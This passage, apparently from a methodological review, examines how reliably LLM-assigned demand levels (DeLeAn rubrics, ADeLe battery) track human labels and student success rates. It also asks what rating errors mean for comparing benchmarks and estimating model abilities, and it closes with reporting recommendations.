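Models may also be relying on surface features such as verbs. Faraji and colleagues tested a much simpler program that counts words and gives extra weight to verbs. It scored 0.68 to 0.82 on new questions from the collection it had learned from, but its score fell by 0.25 on average on questions from another collection. Because a program can reproduce much of one collection's labelling from wording alone, a high score is weak evidence that a model's ratings are based on the thinking a question requires.

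The drop between collections also reflects differences between the people who labelled them. In 2009, Näsström reported kappas of only 0.41 to 0.47 between people who applied the revised taxonomy to educational standards. Karpen and Welch reported 46% agreement in 2016 when pharmacy lecturers classified exam questions. For *RouterArena* (2025), a platform that compares systems for choosing which model should answer a query, 18 student volunteers and DeepSeek-V3.1 classified 450 benchmark questions under the same instructions. They chose the same level for 54.9% of the questions and were at least two levels apart on 23.3%. GPT-4o and the human consensus were that far apart on only 2% of items for critical thinking, which suggests that describing each DeLeAn level in detail improved agreement.

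Norman Webb's 1997 depth-of-knowledge framework might make a better comparison. The education magazine Kappan says it concerns the cognitive demand of a task "rather than just its difficulty level". Comparisons between models and trained coders are harder to find for Webb's levels than for Bloom's.

### Can models predict how students will do?

Student results have an advantage over expert labels because nobody has to agree on what a level means. Researchers usually ask a model how difficult an item is for students, then correlate its estimates with students' results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, did this with 21 models and four sets of exam questions. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, used ten models and the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take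 Out Your Calculators*, used mathematics questions from a test that the US government gives to a representative sample of students. The table shows GPT-4o separately because that model produced the DeLeAn levels.

| Exam | Items | Study | Correlation, all models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | Li and colleagues | −0.01 to 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | Li and colleagues | −0.01 to 0.49 | 0.48 |
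| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | Li and colleagues | 0.08 to 0.50 | 0.38 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | Li and colleagues | 0.03 to 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Brazilian ENEM | 1,031 | Brant and colleagues | 0.10 to 0.37 | 0.32 |
| US school mathematics | 631 | Acquaye and colleagues | −0.14 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

GPT-4o's results for the two mathematics exams are surprisingly different. Li and colleagues gave the models the correct answer and compared their ratings with three official categories (easy, medium and hard). Acquaye and colleagues asked what percentage of students in a school grade would succeed, which is harder to estimate. The prompt also affects the estimates. When Brant and colleagues tried eight prompts, GPT-4o's estimates varied more than any other model's, with a typical standard deviation of 1.6 points on a ten-point scale.

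Newer models do somewhat better. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to rate items from two American medical licensing exams, one for doctors and one for physician assistants. Its ratings correlated with the items' difficulty at 0.44 and 0.49. The doctors' items were a subset of the 667 on which Li and colleagues' best model had reached 0.36.

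#### Why an easy item can mislead a model

To predict how many students will get a question wrong, a model has to predict where they will make mistakes, and its own errors are little help if it hardly makes any. Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge. Of the medical items that people found hardest (the top third by difficulty), 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

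The curse seems to affect the level of a model's ratings more than their order. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models sort questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard. GPT-5.4 called 92% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones easy. Its rank correlation with the true categories was 0.40, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.45, but its weighted kappa was half as high (0.20 against 0.40). All ten of Brant and colleagues' models also rated questions as too easy, and OpenAI's o3 rated them about three points out of ten too low.

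A stronger model replacing GPT-4o as the DeLeAn annotator might therefore assign lower levels throughout but rank the items about as well. DeLeAn's anchors should limit this, but in Wang and colleagues' tests, three labelled examples raised GPT-5's kappa only from 0.20 to 0.25 at best, and lowered GPT-4.1's from 0.58 to 0.51 or less.

One of Li and colleagues' results is more encouraging for DeLeAn. They tested whether a model rates the items it gets wrong as more difficult than those it gets right. The average AUROC was 0.56, and GPT-4o's was 0.60, so the ratings contained little information about the models' own failures. This fits the earlier evidence that GPT-4o's levels are not specially suited to predicting its own performance.

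#### Simulated students and paired comparisons

Acquaye and colleagues had models answer each question as 300 imaginary pupils at four skill levels, instead of asking for a difficulty rating, and counted how many pupils were right. In their main results, the correlation between these counts and real success rates was between 0.42 and 0.78 for single models. Averaging three of the best models raised it to between 0.75 and 0.82, though the researchers seem to have picked the three after seeing their results on the same questions.

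Models that were worse at mathematics simulated pupils better. Google's Gemma models, which solved 56–83% of the questions themselves, did best, while a Llama model that solved 92% did relatively poorly. The method predicts how many pupils will get a question wrong much better than it predicts which wrong answer they will choose. The simulated pupils' most popular wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31–47% of questions.

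Xiong and colleagues tried asking which of two items is harder. They turned the answers into a score $s$ for each item with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

With Gemma 4, the best open model tested, this raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.42 for the doctors' exam and from 0.41 to 0.44 for the other exam. Each model compared every pair twice, once in each order. An older Gemma model's answers were reliable but had almost no validity. It gave the same answer both times for more than 80% of pairs, but those consistent answers were right only 57% of the time on one exam and 54% on the other.

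Paired comparisons might also improve demand ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that 10 to 15 comparisons per item were usually enough. For the ADeLe battery, ten comparisons per item, each presented in both orders, would take about 161,000 prompts per scale, ten times the current number. The comparisons would only rank the items, so researchers would have to include the rubric's anchors among them to recover levels from 0 to 5.

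### Testing DeLeAn against success rates

Weak predictions of exam results do not refute the DeLeAn rubrics, because the rubrics don't require raters to predict how students will do. But the levels come with a rule of thumb about how many people can solve an item, and Zhou and colleagues did not check it against measured success rates. Romero and colleagues' recalibration concerns the spacing of the scales, which is a separate question from whether GPT-4o puts each item at the level its success rate implies.

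Under the rule of thumb, an item that a share $p$ of people can solve has the level

$$l = 1 - \log_{10} p$$

An item with a 90% success rate is at level 1.05 and one with a 30% success rate is at 1.52. If we took the candidates as the population, most questions in an ordinary exam would therefore lie within about half a level of each other. The studies above tested models on much finer distinctions than DeLeAn requires, and a model that does badly on those could still separate level 1 from level 4.

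*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) provides data that would suit a first check against human results. Japan tests every pupil in the last year of middle school, and the dataset has all 44 released questions from 2022 in science, mathematics and Japanese, with the results of about 900,000 pupils. GPT-4o could rate these questions on the 18 scales, using the original text and pictures. Researchers could then check whether questions with higher levels had lower success rates within each subject, and whether the levels predicted success better than question length or simply asking how difficult each question is.

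Researchers would need to allow for guessing, because 20 of the 44 questions are multiple choice. If half the pupils choose correctly among four options, and those who don't know the answer guess at random, only a third know it. The small number of questions is a bigger problem. A correlation of 0.45 across 44 questions would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 to 0.66, and 44 questions are too few to separate the effects of 18 scales. Japan has run the assessment almost every year since 2007 and publishes the questions, so researchers could add more.

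The science results show how hard it would be to check the levels themselves and not just their order. DeLeAn puts middle-school science at level 2, which should mean a success rate of about 10%, but the pupils averaged 49.7%. The level may be too high, or the rule may describe a population that includes adults who have forgotten their school science or never studied it, while the pupils had learned it recently.

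These questions could not test the higher levels either, although there would be enough pupils to do so. If a national assessment included one level-4 item, about 900 of the 900,000 pupils should solve it, which is enough to measure the success rate precisely.

#### Should demand match human difficulty at all?

One defence of demand ratings is that people also fail because they are tired, short of time or badly taught, none of which changes what a question requires. Pollitt and colleagues separate demand from difficulty for this reason. Teaching seems to explain why their subtraction question was harder in England than in Scotland.

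The two countries differ by only a tenth of a level on DeLeAn's scale, so ordinary differences in teaching may not matter much. Other causes can matter more. In the geography question about a valley, printing one word in bold raised the success rate enough to lower the question from level 2.1 to level 1.4, although a rater who judged only the geography would have no reason to change the level.

The reply is also harder for Zhou and colleagues to use than for Pollitt and colleagues. On the knowledge scales, Zhou and colleagues based the rule of thumb on how many people reach each stage of education, so a topic has a high level partly because few people have been taught it. They can't dismiss a low success rate on the grounds that pupils weren't taught the topic. They could give up the claim about populations and define the levels by the rubrics alone, but they would lose their main reason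 for treating a 3 in logic as equal to a 3 in chemistry.

Researchers could use the Japanese data to check how often the objection applies. The official reports give the share of pupils who gave each type of answer to each question. A low success rate on a question rated high for quantitative reasoning would be fair evidence for that rating if most of the wrong answers came from setting up the wrong calculation, but weak evidence if most came from misreading a diagram. Failures from lack of time should be most common near the end of the test, so researchers could also check whether late questions have lower success rates than earlier ones with the same levels.

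## Are the levels stable enough to compare benchmarks?

Levels can correctly show which of two benchmarks is more demanding even if they don't accurately predict how many people would solve an item. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe the DeLeAn scales as absolute and say that the scales make otherwise dissimilar tasks comparable. This is true only if an item's level doesn't depend on irrelevant features of its benchmark, such as whether the questions come with answer options.

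Researchers compare benchmarks by their demand profiles, which show how many items are at each level of each scale. Zhou and colleagues look for sensitivity and specificity in these profiles. A benchmark is sensitive if its items cover a wide range of levels on the capability it is meant to test, and specific if its items don't also demand a lot of other capabilities.

Sensitivity matters because items far below a model's ability are a poor measure of it. For example, if two models had logical reasoning abilities of 4 and 5, and success followed a logistic curve with a slope of 1, they would succeed on 88% and 95% of level 2 items, but on 27% and 50% of level 5 items. A benchmark of level 2 items would therefore show little difference between them. Specificity matters because a failure on an item that needs both law and logic doesn't show which of the two the model lacked.

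### The 20 benchmarks in ADeLe

On several scales, the battery has one cluster of items at level 0 and another around levels 3 and 4. Zhou and colleagues think this is because most benchmarks don't test the relevant capability, while the few that test it use items meant to distinguish current models. The table shows the main patterns they found in individual benchmarks.

| Pattern | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
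| High demands for knowledge of their own field | ChemLLMBench, OmniMath, MedCalcBench, SciBench |
| Low demands on every scale | Date Arithmetic, GRE & GMAT, MCTACO, TimeDial, TimeQA |
| Mixed demands | Civil Service Examination, LSAT, MMLU-Pro |
| One intended domain, but high demands elsewhere | TempReason, TruthQuest |
| Narrow range of levels | Language (from the LiveBench collection) |

The Civil Service Examination is their main example of poor specificity. It is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its items require considerable competence on almost every scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. LiveBench's Reasoning benchmark, which its designers meant to test only logical and spatial reasoning, has the same problem.

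No written benchmark can be perfectly specific, since every question needs some verbal comprehension. An extra demand does little harm if it stays well below the tested models' ability, but more if it rises with the intended demand, because models will then fail harder items for two reasons at once.

The evidence on sensitivity is weaker for the benchmarks about time. Zhou and colleagues say TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA cover only a narrow range of temporal reasoning. But DeLeAn has no scale for temporal reasoning, so a profile can't show this directly.

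They also suggest that the benchmarks with low demands may be too easy. This is hard to reconcile with their decision to keep only benchmarks on which models like GPT-4 scored below 75%. They may have applied that limit to the larger collections these benchmarks come from. Otherwise, models must fail many of these items for reasons that the levels don't measure.

### How much reasoning do "reasoning" benchmarks need?

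Some papers conclude from benchmark results that language models can reason, and others that they can't. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues argue that these papers disagree largely because their benchmarks make different demands. They rated 12 widely cited benchmarks on the DeLeAn scales, counting logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and conceptualisation as the reasoning scales. The table combines GPQA with Diamond, its harder subset.

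| Benchmark | Typical reasoning levels | Other notable demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | About 1 | Few |
| GSM8K (primary-school mathematics) | Low | Elementary knowledge |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 2–3 | Formal sciences |
| GPQA and GPQA Diamond (expert science) | About 3 | Advanced knowledge |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many fields) | About 3 | Advanced knowledge |
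| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied tasks) | 3–4 | Volume, atypicality |
| OlymMATH Easy (olympiad mathematics) | About 3, some 4 | Formal sciences |
| OlymMATH Hard | Mostly 4, a few 5 | Formal sciences |
| RIMO-N (olympiad problems with numerical answers) | Mostly 4 | Formal sciences, volume, atypicality |
| RIMO-P (olympiad proofs) | Mostly 4 | As RIMO-N, with more verbal expression |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4–5 | Formal sciences, volume, atypicality |

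DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's larger R1, scores near the maximum on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, somewhat less on GPQA, and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Microsoft describes the same contrast as scores above 90% on less demanding tests and below 15% on more demanding ones. Someone could conclude that the model reasons well or that it doesn't, depending on whether they looked only at GSM8K or only at OlymMATH Hard.

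The profiles offer a plausible explanation. GSM8K needs little reasoning and OlymMATH Hard needs a lot. GPQA needs about as much reasoning as OlymMATH Easy but far more scientific knowledge, which a small distilled model probably lacks.

It is less clear that the levels explain the size of the score drop between the two halves of OlymMATH. A drop from 61.8% to 13.3% lowers the log odds of success by about 2.4. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the items would have to be 2.4 levels more demanding, but the typical reasoning level rises by less than one. Zhou and colleagues reply that the rise happens near the model's ability, where the model's curve is steepest. The slope would still have to be above 2.4 if reasoning alone caused the drop. Metacognitive demands also rise moderately, and atypicality and volume rise slightly, so the combined increases may explain the drop. Researchers could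 test this by using the model's assessor to predict both scores from the levels.

The analysis is useful even when two benchmarks have similar reasoning levels. RIMO-P asks for proofs, which a language model grades strictly, stopping at the first flawed step. Its creators attributed the lower scores on RIMO-P than on RIMO-N to weak mathematical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues point out that RIMO-P demands only slightly more reasoning than RIMO-N but much more verbal expression, and that it is graded differently.

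Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument about *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely publicised 2025 paper. In it, Shojaee and colleagues made puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi larger until reasoning models failed, and concluded that the models' reasoning was limited. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs take seven moves and ten take 1,023, but the procedure is the same. Zhou and colleagues found that larger puzzles mainly raised volume, while the reasoning levels stayed roughly between 2 and 4.

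The River Crossing puzzle's high levels for mind modelling suggest an error in the ratings. Zhou and colleagues explain these levels by the need to understand which characters are compatible, but the puzzle's rules specify who may travel with whom, so the solver doesn't have to work out what anyone thinks. The celebrity question raised the same doubt about this scale.

Comparisons between these profiles are more reliable when the gap is large. SVAMP and USAMO 2025 are at least three levels apart on reasoning, much more than rating errors are likely to produce. BIG-Bench Extra Hard and OlymMATH Easy overlap too much to rank from their published descriptions. USAMO 2025 also has only six problems, so moving one from level 4 to level 5 raises the share at level 5 by 17 percentage points.

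### From levels to a model's ability

A benchmark's profile comes only from the ratings. To describe a subject model, Zhou and colleagues combine the ratings with the model's results in a subject characteristic curve. This curve shows how the model's success rate falls as demand on one scale rises.

They first select the items for each curve. At level 3 for logical reasoning, they include only items rated 3 on that scale and no higher on any other. The medical calculation described earlier is level 5 for applied sciences and lower on everything else, so it counts only towards the applied sciences curve. Without this rule, failing that item could lower the model's measured success at level 3 for logical reasoning, even if it failed because of the medical content. The rule leaves no items at level 0, because every item in the battery is above 0 on at least one scale.

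They then calculate the model's success rate at each level from 1 to 5 and fit a logistic curve to the results. Every level with at least 100 items has the same weight, and levels with fewer items have less. They also add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of 0, which carries half the total weight. This makes the curve fall eventually, even for a model that does well at every level tested.

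The ability is the area under the curve to the right of level 0. If the curve has slope $a$ and reaches 50% at level $b$, the area is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{dx}{1+e^{a(x-b)}} = \frac{1}{a}\ln\left(1+e^{ab}\right)$$

For a steep curve, this area is almost exactly $b$, which is why Zhou and colleagues also describe ability as the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The two definitions differ for flat curves. If a curve reaches 50% at level 3, the area is 3.05 with a slope of 1 but 4.14 with a slope of 0.3. Curves for social sciences are among the flattest, so a model's ability on that scale may be noticeably higher than the level at which it succeeds half the time.

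#### What rating errors do to a curve

Rating errors make a curve flatter, because each group then contains some items from neighbouring levels. Suppose a model solves 90% of items that are truly at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 10% at level 5. The annotator is right about 60% of items, rates 20% one level too high and rates 20% one level too low. If a benchmark has equally many items at the three levels, the model's success rate on items *rated* 4 is

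$$0.2(0.9) + 0.6(0.5) + 0.2(0.1) = 0.50$$

so the errors cancel. Now suppose that an easier benchmark has nine items at level 3 for every three at level 4 and one at level 5. Many of the items rated 4 are then really at level 3, and the success rate rises to 67%. The same model would appear more able on the easier benchmark, although its true success rate at each level is the same.

This limits one of the method's main attractions. Copying the level-5 items on Llama's natural sciences curve leaves Llama's ability score at 4.3, because each copy keeps the same rating, including any error. But a new benchmark with a different mix of true levels can change the score. Zhou and colleagues have some evidence that the mix makes little difference within the battery. They randomly removed 90% of the items whose profiles closely resembled those of other items, which left a 6,179-item version called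 ADeLe-Light. The models' ability profiles barely changed. However, the remaining items kept their original ratings and came from the same benchmarks, so this test would not reveal most of the effects of rating error.

The rule for choosing items is also a problem, because a single high rating can move an item to a different level or curve. Suppose an item is truly at level 3 on four scales and lower on the rest, and the annotator has a 20% chance of rating each of the four one level too high. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%. The item would then count as level 4 on one or more of the four scales and drop out of the level-3 groups for the others. Because such items are easier than their new level implies, they would tend to raise the model's estimated abilities.

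The question about fertilisation is a real example. GPT-4o rated it 4 for applied sciences, the question's highest level on any scale, so GPT-4o's correct answer counts as evidence that it can handle undergraduate applied science. The human rating of 0 would have kept the question off the applied sciences curve.

Prunty and colleagues avoid this rule by fitting one statistical model to all of an item's demands together. Their method also gives wider uncertainty intervals for capabilities that few items test. But it treats the levels as exact, so those intervals don't account for rating errors either.

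#### How precise are the curves?

The supplement gives the average width of the 95% confidence intervals around the success rates for levels 2 to 5 of each scale. Of the 72 widths, 59 are 0.06 or less, or at most six percentage points. The widest are 0.174 for mind modelling at level 5 and 0.171 for spatio-physical reasoning at level 2. The widths for verbal expression are above 0.10 at all four levels. Zhou and colleagues call the widths generally small and note that the fitted curve uses all the levels together.

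However, the widths look too small for the number of items. The applied sciences curve has 229 items at level 2, so the interval would be about 0.13 wide for a model that answered half of them correctly and about 0.08 wide for one that answered 90% correctly. The published average width is 0.013. The mind modelling curve has only 13 items at level 5, so a model with a 50% success rate would have an interval about 0.5 wide.

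Even correct intervals would show only how much a success rate might change with another sample of items that had the same ratings, not how much it might change if the ratings were wrong. A scale with thousands of items can therefore have very narrow intervals even when rating errors have put its curve in the wrong place.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Random errors matter much less when researchers compare averages over whole benchmarks. GPT-4o's average agreement of 0.86 with people corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.9 level per item. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the error in the mean level of a 500-item benchmark is

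$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.04$$

For the difference between two such benchmarks, it is about 0.06, so a difference of 0.3 would be far too large for random errors to explain.

But if GPT-4o rated multiple-choice questions 0.3 levels higher than open questions with the same demands, perhaps because the options give it more to consider, a multiple-choice benchmark would appear 0.3 levels more demanding than an equally demanding open one. Rating 50,000 items would reduce the random error to 0.004 but leave this bias unchanged. The bias would largely cancel if both benchmarks were multiple-choice.

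Researchers could measure this bias by rating the same questions with and without the answer options. Ratings on some scales should change, since choosing an answer usually requires less verbal expression than writing one. A change in the natural sciences rating would be harder to justify if the question required the same science in both formats.

Random mistakes can also bias ratings at the ends of the scale. An item at level 0 can only be overrated, so any mistakes by the annotator raise the mean above 0 for a benchmark that needs no mind modelling. If the annotator mistakenly gives 5% of its items a 2, the mean is 0.1.

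#### Comparing the share of demanding items

Researchers often want to know what share of a benchmark's items reach a high level. Let $p$ be the true share at level 4 or above, $h$ the chance that the annotator recognises such an item, and $f$ the chance that it wrongly puts a less demanding item there. The observed share is

$$q = hp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose 10% of the items in one benchmark and 30% in another truly reach level 4, and the annotator is right 85% of the time, both for items that reach the level and for items that don't. Then $h$ is 0.85 and $f$ is 0.15. The observed shares are 22% and 36%, so the errors more than double the first share and reduce the gap from 20 points to 14, but the benchmarks are still in the correct order.

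If the annotator's error rates differ between two benchmarks and the true gap is small, the less demanding benchmark can appear more demanding. For example, demanding items might make up 20% of the first benchmark and 25% of the second. If the annotator underrates 15% of those items in both benchmarks, but overrates 25% of the less demanding items in the first and 15% in the second, the observed shares are 37% and about 33%.

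An accuracy of about 85% is realistic for GPT-4o on at least one scale. When people rated 50 items for critical thinking, they put eight at level 4 or 5. GPT-4o put six of those eight at level 4 or 5 and 38 of the other 42 below level 4. With only eight demanding items, the estimate of $h$ is very rough.

If $h$ and $f$ are known for each benchmark, the equation gives the true share:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{h-f}$$

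Measuring them takes many human ratings. If humans rated 50 randomly chosen items from the benchmark where the true share is 10%, the 95% margin of error on the corrected share would be about ±14 percentage points. With 500 items, it would be about ±4.5 points.

Rating errors are less likely to explain a large difference between benchmarks. *KLEAR* (2026) rates 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks on a different scale, from 0 to 3, for how hard it is to apply knowledge to the case in the question. At level 0, the solver only has to recall a fact or rule. *KLEAR* assigns this level to 50.6% of questions in KMMLU-Pro and 73.6% in KMMLU-Redux. If the true shares were equal, the annotator's error rates would have to differ by at least 23 percentage points between the two benchmarks to produce that gap. This is possible but would be surprising for benchmarks with such similar origins.

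### What different comparisons require

The safest comparison uses one annotator to rate two benchmarks on one scale. The comparison can hold even if the annotator is wrong about some items, or wrong on average, as long as its errors are similar on both benchmarks. One example is the conclusion that OlymMATH Hard needs more logical reasoning than GSM8K. Another is the comparison between the two halves of OlymMATH, whose similar formats make the annotator's bias less likely to differ between them.

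If different annotators rate two benchmarks, any difference in how severely they rate affects the comparison. If one developer published a profile made with GPT-4o and another published one made with Gemini, the annotators alone could account for a gap of a whole level in everyday knowledge, as their ratings of the questions about time showed. The simplest solution is to have one annotator rate both benchmarks again.

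It is easy to compare levels on different scales without noticing, but the comparison works only if a level means the same amount of demand on each. For example, Zhou and colleagues say that GPQA is hard mainly because of knowledge, since its knowledge levels are high and its reasoning levels are around 3. That follows only if a 3 for logic is less demanding than a 5 for chemistry. They have better evidence for the claim in the scores of models that are strong in knowledge and weak in reasoning, or the reverse.

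The recalibration by Romero and colleagues could support comparisons between scales because it starts from human test results. But they ask a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed, given who took the original test. Any error in that estimate would carry over into the levels.

Comparing single items requires the most accurate ratings, because errors can't be averaged out. Suppose GPT-4o rates one item 3 and another 4, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.9 level. If all true levels are equally likely beforehand, there is about a 78% chance that the second item is more demanding. With ratings two levels apart, the chance is about 94%. A developer can therefore use levels to find items worth inspecting, but shouldn't reject an item because of a one-level difference.

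Model results can provide a separate check on comparisons between benchmarks. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) presents BSDProbe, a method that orders models by strength and has each one answer every item several times. It uses how often the models are right and how much their answers vary to show where in the order they start to succeed, without anyone rating the item's demands. If one benchmark was rated more demanding than another, but weaker models could already solve it, researchers would have reason to examine the ratings. However, the method can't identify which capability an item needs, and its results depend on the reference models.

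### When models pass the top level

Level 5+ includes everything from graduate-level knowledge to problems that only a handful of people could solve. This wide range matters little while models fail most of these items, but the strongest models that Zhou and colleagues tested already had success rates well above zero at level 5, and newer models are far more capable.

If every problem in a mathematics benchmark is rated 5+ for formal sciences, models could go from solving almost none of them to solving almost all of them, and the level of the problems they solve would still be 5+. A newer benchmark whose problems no model could solve would also be rated 5+.

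Abilities also become unreliable near the top, because the curve has to extend beyond the data. Suppose a model solves 90% of items at level 4 and 80% at level 5. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at level 6.7. If the model solved 83% at level 5 instead, the curve would reach 50% at level 7.6, so a difference of three percentage points would raise its ability by almost a whole level. For a model that solves 98% at every level, a curve that reaches 50% at level 9 and one that reaches it at level 12 both fit every success rate to within two percentage points. The choice between them depends mostly on the artificial point at level 20 and how the curve is fitted.

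Questions with wrong answer keys make the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues note that such questions may keep scores from ever reaching 100%. When a model fails only 2% of questions, wrong answer keys could account for many of its failures. Those failures would not reflect the model's ability and need not become more common as demand rises.

Zhou and colleagues expected in the 2025 preprint that the scales would need extending. They proposed keeping the present rubrics and rating items at level 5+ again with a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+. This would preserve the old levels below 5, and an annotator would never have to distinguish eleven levels at once. But a very demanding item that the first rubric wrongly placed at level 4 would never reach the second.

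The meaning of the new levels is also unclear. By the rule of thumb, one person in a billion can solve an item at level 10, which is about eight people alive today, and fewer than one could solve an item at level 11. No human sample could test such levels, and a problem that nobody has solved would have no level under the rule. The second rubric could instead define its levels by features of the work, such as how many new ideas a proof needs, but experts would then have to show that the steps between levels were consistent with those below level 5.

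New items matter as much as new levels. Zhou and colleagues suggest using less adversarial versions of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The extension would need many items that current models still fail, because only those items can show where those models' curves fall.

### What a careful comparison should report

Anyone who uses demand levels to compare benchmarks could make the result much easier to trust by reporting the following:

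- **The annotator and the ratings.** Give the exact model version, rubric and prompt, and publish the level of every item so that others can rate the same items again.
- **The whole distribution on each scale.** A mean of 2.5 could describe a benchmark with every item at 2 or 3, or one with half its items at 0 and half at 5.
- **Human ratings from each benchmark.** Choose the items at random and report errors separately for each benchmark, since errors that differ between benchmarks do the most damage.
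- **A second annotator.** Use a model from another developer and say whether the benchmarks keep the same order on each scale.
- **A test of format.** Rate some questions in both formats if one benchmark is multiple-choice and the other is open, and subtract any difference that the demands don't justify.
- **The number of items behind each ability.** Give the count at every level after dropping items with a higher level elsewhere, and say whether the model's success rate actually falls below 50% within the levels tested.
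- **The share of items at level 5+.** If most items in both benchmarks are there, the scale can't show which is more demanding.
- **A prediction made in advance.** Use the levels to predict how several models will score on a new benchmark before running them, and publish the errors.
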